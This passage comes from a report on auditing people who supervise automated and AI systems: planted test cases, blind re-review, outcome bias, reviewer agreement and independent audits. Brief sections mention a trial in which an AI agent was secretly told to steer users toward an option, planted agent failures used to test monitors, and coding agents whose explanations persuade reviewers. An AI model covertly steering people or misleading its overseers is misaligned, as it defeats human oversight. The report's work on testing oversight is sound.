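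*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, an airport system called Threat Image Projection. It adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately explains that it was not real. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. According to Pistillo and colleagues, US clinical laboratories must also process test samples alongside those from real patients, or face sanctions. The regulator knows the results of the test samples but has not disclosed them.

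Companies that pay people to label images or text for training AI systems also commonly mix in items whose correct labels they already know. Planting cases is easy here because the company can discard the answers and a mistake harms nobody. The company can also give many workers the same items, which makes their results easier to compare but lets them warn each other.

Employers should be as careful about ranking people on planted cases as on ordinary reviews. An operator who catches 80% of planted faults has a 26% chance of missing two or more out of five. Planting five cases for each of 20 operators would therefore give an employer a fair amount of information about the team but very little about most individual operators. Airports can score individual screeners every month because their system can automatically insert test images into a constant stream of bags.

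### Why people miss rare targets

Planted cases might also make operators better at catching real faults, because they make faults seem less rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied an artificial version of baggage screening. When they cut the share of searches with a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Laboratory experiments usually include a target in half of the searches, whereas only about 0.3% of routine mammograms show a cancer.

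Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two reasons why people might miss more targets: they become worse at telling targets from everything else, or they want stronger evidence before reporting one. The results pointed clearly to the second. When targets were rare, people were much readier to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to distinguish targets from everything else showed no reliable change. Professionals, such as radiologists and security officers, did not reliably differ from novices.

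The size of this shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the comparisons that met their criteria because they lacked the data. Most of the experiments they included had targets in 2% to 5% of searches, so an engineer who sees one dangerous request in 2,000 faces a rate well below the usual range.

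These experiments resemble a radiologist's work more than a clerk's, because looking for a weapon in an image is a visual search, while noticing that two documents contradict each other takes reading and reasoning. The tendency to answer "nothing there" could easily affect both tasks, but there is no reason to expect the same miss rates.

Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity. Operators who expect a retrospective review may therefore work more carefully but still miss rare faults more often than common ones.

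### Whether more frequent targets help

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried in later experiments, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people detect more rare targets. In that one, the researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people after each search whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms.

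Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases scattered through the work would help as much as a burst of them. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. They did 250 ordinary searches without feedback, and the T appeared in 10% of them. Some students also had 50 extra searches, spread at random among the ordinary ones, that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. Others had a burst of 50 extra searches in the middle, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the T's in their ordinary searches than they did without the extra searches, and false alarms did not increase.

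The improvement depended on which targets the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In an eye-tracking experiment, students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the researchers had planted most often, which may explain why they missed fewer targets of that kind.

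An employer that plants only commands that delete files might therefore train its engineers to notice those commands without making them more attentive to a script that leaks passwords. Varied test cases should help, but only with faults the employer has thought of. Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting several kinds of weapon would help people find weapons in general.

These experiments also used a far higher proportion of planted cases than most employers could manage. In the first, one in six searches was planted. At that rate, an engineer with 100 real requests a day would also have to handle 20 planted ones. One planted case a week can measure whether an engineer is paying attention, but these results give no reason to think it would make the engineer better at spotting faults. It might still act as a deterrent, since missing a test case can have consequences like those of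 a bad review.

The evidence from real workplaces is thin. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted Threat Image Projection detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are secret. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people look at each case. Planted cases may still be useful, since double screening may itself be effective, but a hospital that already has two readers may gain little from planting cases.

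### What feedback teaches

Feedback helped in Wolfe's bursts, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search made people even more inclined to say that nothing was there. These results are compatible because people learn from feedback how common targets are. During a burst they learn that targets are common, but when targets are rare, feedback on every case mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing.

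An employer should therefore be wary of software that gives a clerk positive feedback after every correct approval. The software could instead give immediate feedback only on planted cases, especially missed ones. Becker and colleagues recommend this partly because a person who overlooks a planted fault and never hears about it has no reason to think faults are common. In their final experiment, planted targets without feedback still helped people find the letter that appeared most often. Students who received feedback did better overall, but the gap did not depend on whether their part of the experiment had planted cases. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of students.

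### Tests with people who review AI work

The closest trial of planted AI errors is Anthropic's test of permission prompts, described earlier, but its paid testers stood in for ordinary users. Pistillo and colleagues report that, by November 2026, nobody had run or published a comparable test of the staff who review agents' work inside AI companies. Apollo Research has planted failures in records of real agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to test the people who act on the monitors' flags.

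Pistillo and colleagues propose such a test for AI companies. A company would plant flaws throughout its agents' work, such as a hidden way for an attacker to get in through a code change, and report the share that got past both the monitors and the people. It would also plant flawed proposals among the major decisions it reserves for humans, such as whether to release a model, and count how many the humans rejected.

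A combined figure could hide poor human review. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, its automated monitors catch 90, and its staff catch one of the remaining ten. The company could report that it caught 91%, although its staff caught only a tenth of what reached them. It should publish the results for each stage separately, and distinguish flaws that a reviewer missed from flaws in records that nobody reviewed, because more careful reading would help only with the first kind.

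Another trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite gives some reason to expect poor results. In 86% of cases, people working with an AI agent chose the option that researchers had secretly told it to favour. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen that option anyway, and a favoured option is not necessarily a bad one. But the result is still a reason to test whether people reject flawed recommendations, as well as whether they notice dangerous commands.

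### Test cases that operators recognise

Planted cases overstate an operator's performance if they look different from real ones. A clerk may learn that the test claims always have round numbers or arrive on a Monday, and catch every one without reading the others any more carefully. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so test results plausibly overstate how much people would catch in real work.

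*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in psychology papers, ten in each. The errors were so basic that the AI models found them immediately, so the researchers had to make subtler ones, both by inserting mistakes and by deleting necessary information. The same probably applies to benefit claims, where a missing document can be a better test than an absurd income figure because a clerk has to know which documents are required to notice that one is missing.

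*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and spread 12 of them across three copies of each paper so that no copy contained an unusual number. An employer could also grade its test cases, because the remedy would depend on which kind an operator misses. An operator who misses a blatant fault probably did not look, but one who misses a subtle fault may have looked without knowing enough to recognise it.

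Someone also has to check that each planted fault is a real fault. If one planted case in ten is acceptable, even a perfect operator will appear to miss 10%. In *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers saw the original and altered versions of an experiment side by side and had to pick the sounder design. They then learned what the alteration was and judged whether it was a fair and consequential flaw. Employers could ask experienced operators from another team to run the same check before using a test case.

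The employer can make test cases more realistic by building them from faults that operators missed in the past. It should also retire each case after a few uses, because operators talk to each other. To find out whether operators can recognise test cases, it can show them a mixture of real and planted faults afterwards and ask which were planted. If they do much better than chance, the catch rate is weak evidence of how they handle real work.

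Operators may also mistake a real danger for a test. A screener who assumes that a gun on the screen is a test image, or an engineer who assumes that a suspicious command came from the audit team, could treat it too casually. Operators must respond to a suspected test exactly as they would to a real danger, and the system should reveal a test only after they have responded.

### False alarms and planted cases that escape

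An operator who expects test cases may start rejecting things that are fine. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but they acknowledge that harder tasks could produce more, since their students made very few in any condition. Bursts of frequent targets did increase false alarms in Wolfe's experiments.

When real faults are rare, even a small increase in the false alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each extra fault caught. Suppose planted cases raise the share of dangerous requests that the engineer catches from 71% to 79%, about the improvement that Becker's students showed for the letter planted most often. The engineer would catch about one more dangerous request a year. If the engineer also wrongly refused one more harmless request in every 100, that would add about 220 needless refusals a year. This could be well worth it if the dangerous request would have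 destroyed a customer's data, but not if the damage would have taken an hour to repair.

To measure this effect, an employer has to count wrong rejections as well as missed faults. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* included a clean copy of every paper for this purpose. In ordinary work most cases are already clean, so a reviewer can check how many of a random sample of the operator's rejections were justified. An employer that rewards staff only for catching planted faults gives them a reason to reject anything doubtful.

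The most serious risk is that an operator approves a planted fault and it takes effect. A fictitious gun on an X-ray image poses no such risk, which is one reason the method suits airports. But a planted flaw in a real code base could reach customers, and an altered benefit claim could stop somebody's payment. The software should intercept a test case as soon as the operator approves it, before any command runs or money moves. If the employer cannot guarantee this, it should run the test in a copy of the system.

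Test cases should also have harmless contents, in case the interception fails. A planted command can appear to delete files but point to an empty folder, and a planted claim can belong to an invented person instead of altering a real claim. Someone outside the team should keep a list of every test case and confirm that each has been removed. In a hospital, this person would also have to make sure that a fictitious scan did not end up in a patient's record.

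Companies can plant far fewer kinds of test cases for safety operators. A company cannot make a test car swerve towards a pedestrian on a public road to see whether the operator reacts. It could introduce faults on a closed track or in a simulator, but the operator would know it wasn't an ordinary shift. On public roads, the company would have to rely mainly on random samples of video, which can show whether operators are watching the road but not whether they would react in time.

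## Judging the record and acting on what it shows

Reviewers have the right answer for a planted test case, but they must judge most of an operator's work from the record, often weeks later and sometimes knowing that it ended badly. They can fail in much the same way as operators do when watching machines. They may blame an operator for bad luck, or accept the machine's answer because it is on the screen in front of them.

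### One claim, step by step

An employer should write down what a careful supervisor does before reviewers see a case, because reviewers who set the standard afterwards can easily choose one that the supervisor happens to have broken. For example, if a clerk approves benefit claims after software has assessed the claimants as eligible, the standard might require the clerk to open the income records and compare them with what each claimant declared.

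In a blind re-decision, the reviewer starts with only the documents that the clerk could have opened at the time. The software's assessment, the clerk's decision and anything that happened later stay hidden. The reviewer decides the claim, writes down the answer and the reasons, and only then looks at the software's assessment and the clerk's decision.

If the software, the clerk and the reviewer all agree, the reviewer still has to check the log to see whether the clerk read the claim, because a clerk who approves everything unread will be right whenever the software is. If the reviewer would have refused a claim the clerk approved, the clerk hasn't necessarily made an error. A second reviewer can decide the claim without seeing the earlier decisions, which shows whether the disagreement comes from the case or from the first reviewer.

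The reviewer then asks the clerk how they reached the decision, before revealing any verdict. The clerk may know about something the record leaves out, such as a phone call to the claimant's employer. A clerk who handles hundreds of claims may also have forgotten this one, so being unable to explain it is not evidence of carelessness.

Next, the reviewer classifies any lapse by its cause. In *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, reviewers first reassessed old scans blind. One of them then learned which patients had developed cancer, scored the original reports, and sorted the misses into technical limitations, abnormalities nobody saw, abnormalities someone saw but misinterpreted, and failures of communication or follow-up. A clerk's lapses can be sorted in a similar way. Failing to open the income records calls for a different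 response from opening and misreading them.

That study also shows how hard it is to keep hindsight out of a review. The reviewer already knew where the tumour was when scoring whether a colleague should have noticed it. An employer can avoid this by having reviewers judge the operator's care before they learn the outcome.

Finally, the reviewer records the standard, the evidence, the blind decision, the clerk's reply and the finding, even if the review was clean.

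This procedure needs a small change for video, because a safety operator watching the road makes no decision that a reviewer could repeat. The employer can instead end the clip before anything happens and mix it with clips from uneventful drives. A reviewer rating the operator's attention then can't tell which drive ended in a crash.

### What knowing the outcome does to a reviewer

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students gave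 the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.7 points. Most of the students the researchers asked afterwards said outcomes should not count, but their ratings showed the bias. Four students said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given better ratings to the successes.

In a medical case, students might have suspected that the doctor knew more than was in the description. Baron and Hershey therefore repeated the test with simple gambles, where there was nothing more to know. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated the decision to take the $200 lower if they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

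The original sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and again found the bias.

Hindsight bias is a separate mistake, in which people who know what happened overestimate how predictable it was. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes the classic experiment, in which five groups of students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible results. The researchers told each of four groups that a different result had occurred. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports that being told a result made people think it had been more likely, and that they were largely unaware of the effect.

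This finding is less secure than the one about outcomes. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments. Two failed, including one from 2025. The third, which had 890 people in its main study, succeeded.

A reviewer can make both mistakes about the same event. Suppose an engineer approved a setup script that deleted a customer's data. Hindsight bias makes the reviewer think that anyone would have recognised the script as dangerous. Outcome bias makes the reviewer rate the approval as careless even after accepting that the script looked like hundreds of harmless ones.

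Hindsight bias affects experienced professionals too. Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019), in *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality*, invited 93 clinicians to score the care in three invented cases. The medical blog St Emlyn's, in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, reports that they concluded clinicians sometimes judged identical care much more harshly when the patient died. Banham-Hall and Stevens also warn that reviewers may overlook errors when the patient survives. Overlooked errors may be the bigger problem in reviewing operators, because nearly all of their lapses end harmlessly.

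An outcome can still be useful evidence when the record is poor. Baron and Hershey point out that it may reveal information the decision-maker had and the judge lacks. A disaster is a reasonable ground for suspicion if the log shows only that an engineer clicked "approve", but it adds much less evidence if the log shows every file the engineer opened. Better records therefore help reviewers judge operators fairly as well as catch their lapses.

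### Why the reviewer should not see the machine's answer

A reviewer who begins with the software's assessment may follow a wrong answer for the same reasons the clerk did. The reviewer also knows that the clerk has already agreed with it. If both rely on the software, the reviewer will sign off on the same error.

Medical imaging provides the best evidence that seeing an earlier answer matters, although that answer came from a person rather than an AI. Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, had 119 scans read twice by eight specialists at a Montreal hospital. The researchers returned each scan to the next day's work as if it were new and hid the first report. The specialists knew about the study, but fewer than 1% of their patients were in it, so they couldn't guess which ones.

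In 15.1% of the scans, the two reports contradicted each other on a clinically relevant finding or one left it out. In another 9.2%, both mentioned the finding but differed on its location or severity. The researchers had expected disagreement in about 5% of scans. Most of the disagreements did not affect the patient's treatment, but some concerned whether a tumour had come back.

Guérin and colleagues think that blinding was the main reason they found so much. They cite a meta-analysis of CT scans in which second readers reported major disagreements in 2.0% of cases when they could see the first report, and in 12.1% when they couldn't. Only five of the studies were blind, and they may have differed from the rest in many other ways, so the sixfold gap is probably a poor estimate of blinding's effect. Even a much smaller effect would be a strong reason to hide the first answer.

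Hiding the software's answer from the reviewer takes some care, because the software may reveal it by highlighting a region of the scan, putting the suspicious documents first or pre-filling a form. The reviewer also needs about as much time as a careful operator would, so an employer can do fewer blind reviews than quick ones. A possible compromise is to have reviewers re-decide a small number of cases blind to find some where the software was wrong, then check what all the operators who handled similar cases did.

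### How far two reviewers agree

An employer can test its reviewers by giving two of them the same records and comparing their answers. Simple agreement is misleading when lapses are rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no lapse" will agree most of the time, whatever the records contain.

| | B finds a lapse | B finds no lapse |
|---|---|---|
| A finds a lapse | 2 | 4 |
| A finds no lapse | 4 | 90 |

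They agree on 92 of the 100 approvals. But each found a lapse in six, so if they had picked their six at random, they would still have agreed on a lapse in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of cases and on no lapse in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%, for a total of about 88.7% agreement by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually achieved. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

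κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low figure fits the table, where A and B agreed on only two of the ten approvals that either of them criticised. If lapses had made up half the sample, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

Kappa also depends on what question the reviewers answer. In the Montreal study, it was very high (0.86) for whether a scan showed any clinically relevant finding, but the two reports fully agreed on those findings in only 75.6% of cases. Two reviewers could likewise agree that a clerk was careless but disagree about what the clerk did wrong, which the clerk needs to know to improve.

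### What lenient reviewers hide

Radiologists in North America have reviewed each other's work for years, mostly through a scoring system called RADPEER. A radiologist reading a patient's new scan also looks at an earlier one, with a colleague's report on it in view from the start, and scores the report. In the original version, a score of 1 meant agreement and 4 meant that the colleague had missed something a radiologist should almost always see.

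*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O’Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes a Canadian practice where software chose scans for review at random. Reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the 1,705 reports they scored and found clinically significant errors in 0.6%. They used the score for minor disagreements only twice, or in 0.1% of reviews, compared with 1.4% to 3.6% in other published results. O’Keeffe and colleagues suggest that some reviewers recorded small disagreements as agreement, and cite research that found criticisms in the written comments on reports with a perfect score. The high agreement rate therefore may not mean that the practice was excellent.

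The reviewers also skipped 24% of the scans the software assigned them, and one completed only 75 of 288, which undermines the random selection.

External reviewers seem to find more errors than internal ones. The American Medical Foundation's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports significant errors in 3% to 4% of scans, up to ten times the rate from internal RADPEER reviews. The foundation carries out external reviews itself, so it has an interest in this result. The hospitals that call in external reviewers may also be the ones with problems.

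Even reviewers with no colleague to protect disagree about what counts as an error. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, Bender and colleagues (2012) removed the names from 25 cases that a hospital had listed as discrepancies and asked 21 specialists to score them. Kappa was 0.11, and the specialists disagreed in 20 cases about whether there had been a discrepancy at all. All the cases were doubtful, which tends to lower kappa, so agreement would probably be better on ordinary scans. According to the trade publication Health Imaging, the researchers concluded that RADPEER scores have "little worth".

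Vague wording may be partly to blame. Goldberg-Stein explains in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* that a score of 3 in the original scale did not separate a misreading from a reasonable difference of opinion. Employers that review operators can avoid some of this trouble by asking narrower questions. Two reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a clerk opened the income records than on whether the clerk was "sufficiently careful". Harder cases will still require judgement, and the employer should expect reviewers to disagree about them.

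### Who checks the reviewers

Reviewers often work for the manager whose team they review, and a manager may prefer to hear that all is well. The strongest evidence on how this conflict of interest affects reviews, and how to correct it, comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

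Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A typical audit cost about 24,000 rupees, but taking the required measurements properly would have cost about 40,000 at many of these plants, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

The researchers randomly put about half of the experiment's 473 factories under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

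To find out what happened under the old rules, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the other factories, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

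The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than in the comparison group. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and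 0.14.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, repeating the readings would do little to stop auditors from competing to be lenient.

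An employer could copy most of this. It could assign reviewers to operators at random, pay them from outside the team's budget, and have somebody else repeat one review in five without telling the reviewers which. A reviewer who skims ten records would then have an 89% chance of having at least one of them reviewed again. Repeating a review is easier than repeating a pollution reading because a recording doesn't change between reviews.

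The main difficulty is that carelessness, unlike pollution, often has no true value to measure against. If two honest reviewers agree as poorly as the radiologists did, paying them for agreement would teach them to guess each other's answers. Accuracy pay makes more sense for records with a known answer, such as a video in which an actor uses a phone. For all other records, the second review is more useful for finding reviewers who are consistently more lenient or stricter than the rest.

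In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) found a similar conflict of interest in proposals for auditing AI systems. Many of these proposals rely on audits that the audited company commissions, pays for and controls. The researchers' survey of other industries suggests that auditors also need clear standards and access to the evidence. An independent reviewer offers little protection if they see only the clips a manager has chosen.

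### Letting an AI read everything first

People can examine only a sample of records, but an AI system could read all of them and pass the suspicious ones to a human reviewer. Suppose a company has 20,000 approvals a month, of which 200 are lapses. If the AI flags 80% of the lapses and 5% of the sound approvals, it will flag 1,150 approvals, of which 160 will be lapses. A person who reviewed 1,150 approvals at random would find about 12 lapses.

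The other 990 flags are false alarms, but nobody can tell which ones until someone checks them, so a company should never penalise an operator on the basis of a flag alone. The person who checks the flags is also supervising an AI system and faces the usual temptation to agree with it, so the company has to review that person's work too.

Forty lapses would remain among the 18,850 approvals that the AI did not flag. A reviewer would need to draw about 1,100 of those approvals at random to have a 90% chance of finding even one lapse. Full coverage therefore makes it harder to notice what the AI misses, and testing the AI with planted lapses takes less work.

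An AI reader is most likely to fail where it shares the weaknesses of the system that the operator supervises. Suppose the claims software is wrong in 200 cases and a clerk approves all of them unread. An AI reader that catches 80% of errors in general should catch about 160. But if the reader is built on the same model, or learned from similar data, it might misread the documents in the same way in 140 of them. It could then catch at most 60, and the employer could learn little from its good average about the errors that matter most. Coding agents pose a further problem because the record contains the agent's own explanation of why a command is safe, which may convince the reader as it did the engineer.

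The employer can reduce the overlap by using a different model and hiding the original answer, for the same reasons as with a human reviewer. It can also ask the AI a simpler question, such as whether the clerk opened the income records before approving the claim. The AI can answer that from the log without understanding the claim. An ordinary program would often do just as well, and its mistakes would be more predictable.

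No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared AI and human reviewers at judging records of operators' conduct. The closest result is from Anthropic's test of permission prompts, where an automated classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. But the classifier was judging commands, and a command contains much more evidence about whether it is dangerous than an approval record does about whether anybody read the request.

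### Coaching, retraining, dismissal or a different task

The right response depends on why the lapse happened. Coaching has the best evidence, since it roughly halved the odds of seriously risky driving in the experiment with delivery and oil-field drivers. It suits habits that the operator can change but may not have noticed, such as approving faster towards the end of the day.

Retraining helps operators who lack knowledge. It may help a clerk who opened the income records and misread them, but it will do little for one who knows how to read the records and never opened them. Skitka's experiments also showed that training has a limited effect on overreliance.

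Dismissing a person who keeps breaking a serious rule protects the public and shows everyone else that the rule will be enforced. Dismissal is hard to justify for a single ambiguous record because reviewers often disagree. Managers also tend to avoid a penalty they find excessive, which may be why Uber retrained half of the operators it caught with phones instead of dismissing them.

None of these responses will help if the job itself causes the lapse. To find out, an employer can give the same case to several other operators without telling them what happened. If seven out of ten also approve the script, the prompt probably hides something they need to see. The employer should then change the prompt rather than discipline one engineer, which would be unfair and useless. Likewise, if a lapse becomes common late in long shifts, the shift pattern is probably causing it.

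Redesigning a task usually costs more than warning an operator, which gives managers a reason to blame individuals. An employer can counter this by requiring someone outside the team to look for causes in the task whenever several operators make the same mistake.

### Certain detection or severe punishment

In the deterrence condition described earlier, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty. But reviews of research on crime, including work by Daniel Nagin, who also worked on the call-centre experiment, generally conclude that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a harsher sentence does.

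Most of that research concerns prison, where a harsher sentence may add years that an offender would serve a decade from now. A warning or the loss of a job comes sooner, so the conclusion may not fully carry over. A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, cited by Duflo and colleagues, gives the conclusion some support in a workplace. Higher wages, which gave staff more to lose, reduced corruption there only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

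Severe penalties can also weaken detection. Suppose an employer doubles the penalty for a recorded lapse from 100 to 200 hours' pay, and reviewers who dislike ruining a colleague's career then record 40% of the lapses they examine instead of 80%. The expected penalty for an examined lapse is still 80 hours' pay, but the employer learns of half as many of its operators' lapses.

Frequent checks allow much milder penalties. When the employer reviewed one day in 40, deterring the clerk who saves two hours' pay by skipping the reading took a penalty equal to 100 hours' pay. If software checked the log every day and caught even 30% of lapses, a penalty equal to seven hours' pay would be enough. The clerk might dislike an awkward conversation with a supervisor about as much as losing that pay.

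### How airlines review flights without punishing pilots

Aviation goes further and removes the penalty from some reviews. Airlines record detailed data on routine flights, and software searches it for events such as overly fast landing approaches. In the American version, called Flight Operational Quality Assurance, analysts work without the pilots' names. Only a trusted intermediary, often from the pilots' union, can identify the crew and ask what happened. The regulator does not use data from approved programmes to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

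Airlines also observe pilots in the cockpit through Line Operations Safety Audits. Trained observers sit behind the pilots on ordinary flights and note what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it. They record no names, and a crew can refuse to take part. Pilots may still behave better because they know they are being watched, but the promise of anonymity gives them less reason to change what they normally do.

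These programmes are meant to find problems that pilots would otherwise hide or never notice. If many crews approach one runway too fast, the runway's procedure may be the cause, but the airline learns this only if it can collect honest accounts. Flying became much safer in the decades when the programmes spread, but aircraft and training also improved, so it is unclear from the safety record how much the programmes contributed.

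Non-punitive review is consistent with the evidence on deterrence, because it deals mostly with unintended errors, which penalties can do little to prevent. Pilots still face consequences outside these reviews, since they have to pass regular simulator tests and can lose the right to fly.

The Montreal radiologists were promised similar anonymity. They were surprised by how often they disagreed, and began to discuss what they should report. Guérin and colleagues cite a warning from other radiologists that peer review cannot work well for both coaching and judging at once. An employer could do as the airlines do and tell operators in advance which breaches, such as using a phone at the wheel, will lead to discipline. It could then review everything else without names, though in a team of four everyone will know whose case it was.

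### When operators protect themselves

Operators who expect a review may start making decisions that are easy to defend rather than right. If reviewers criticise clerks only for wrongly agreeing with the software, the safest choice for a clerk is to overrule it whenever there is any doubt. Claimants then wait longer for money they are owed, and the high override rate makes the clerks look diligent.

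The balance of penalties determines how far this goes. Suppose the clerk loses A if a reviewer finds a wrong approval and R if a reviewer finds a wrong refusal, and reviewers are equally likely to find either. A clerk who thinks the software's approval has a probability q of being wrong expects to lose q × A by approving and (1 − q) × R by refusing. Refusing is the safer choice when

q > R / (A + R)

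If a wrong approval costs a clerk 100 hours' pay and a wrong refusal costs ten, the clerk will refuse any claim with more than about a 9% chance of being invalid. If a wrong refusal costs nothing, the clerk will refuse at the slightest doubt. An employer should therefore have reviewers examine refusals as well as approvals, and set the two penalties roughly in proportion to the harm each mistake does to the claimant and the public.

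Clerks also protect themselves by padding their reasons. A clerk who believes reviewers like long explanations will write them and spend less time on the claim. Reviewers can discourage this by limiting explanations to a sentence or two and asking for the one fact that settled the decision. They also have to accept a short answer when the case was simple.

An employer can watch for both responses by comparing the months before and after reviews begin. If overrides rise but blind re-decisions show that most of the new ones are wrong, operators have become more cautious but not more careful. The remedy is to change what reviewers criticise, since more frequent reviews would only produce more needless overrides.

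## Putting an audit programme together

An employer that wants to review its operators has to choose which duty to check, which record to use, the check rate and how to select cases. It also has to decide how much notice to give, who reviews, what happens after a lapse and how to log the checks. These choices affect each other. For example, better records allow a lower check rate, and a higher check rate allows milder consequences.

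### Eight choices for one office

If an office's 20 clerks decide 5,000 benefit claims a week after software has assessed them, each clerk handles 250 claims and has nine minutes per claim in a 37.5-hour week.

The duty should be narrow enough for two reviewers to agree whether a clerk fulfilled it. In this office, clerks must open the claimant's income records and compare them with the declaration before deciding. The software therefore has to log when each clerk opened each document, when they decided, and what recommendation they saw. Each clerk also needs a separate login.

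The employer reviews a random 2% of decisions, or 100 a week. At six minutes each, this takes ten hours, a little over 1% of the clerks' combined working time. Every Monday a computer draws five of each clerk's decisions from the previous week, including refusals, because a single draw from the whole office might easily give one clerk two reviews and another nine. The clerks know this rule but cannot predict which decisions the computer will draw.

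The reviewers do not report to the clerks' manager. Six minutes is enough to read the log and look through the documents, but not to decide most claims again from scratch. The reviewers do that blind for only 20 of the 100 claims, spending 12 minutes on each instead of six, which adds two hours. A second reviewer repeats another 20 reviews without telling the first which ones, which adds another two hours. The total is 14 hours, less than 2% of the clerks' working time.

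When reviewers first find a lapse, the clerk only has to discuss it with them, which may be enough to deter unread approvals. Suppose a clerk approves a whole day's claims unread, which in the earlier examples saved effort worth two hours' pay. Each of the week's five draws has a one in five chance of landing on that day. If reviewers recognise 80% of unread approvals, they have about a 58% chance of catching the clerk. A clerk who would give up three and a half hours' pay to avoid the conversation would then, on average, lose more than they gained by skipping the reading. The employer can keep formal warnings for clerks who continue after coaching or who falsify the record.

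The log of checks, unlike Uber's, should include every review, whether or not it found a lapse. US railroads must keep such a log when they test whether staff follow operating rules, recording the date, time, place and result of each test, who gave it and who took it (49 CFR 217.9, in CustomsMobile's *Program of operational tests and inspections; recordkeeping*). They must also periodically review how many tests each testing officer carried out. An office could copy this to find reviewers who skip difficult cases or never find anything wrong.

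### What ten hours of reviews can miss

Over four weeks, each clerk has 20 decisions reviewed. The table applies the earlier detection formula to those 20, assuming that failures are independent and that reviewers recognise every one.

| Share of claims on which the clerk fails | Chance that reviewers find at least one failure | Chance that they find at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 1% |
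| 5% | 64% | 8% |
| 10% | 88% | 32% |
| 25% | More than 99% | 91% |

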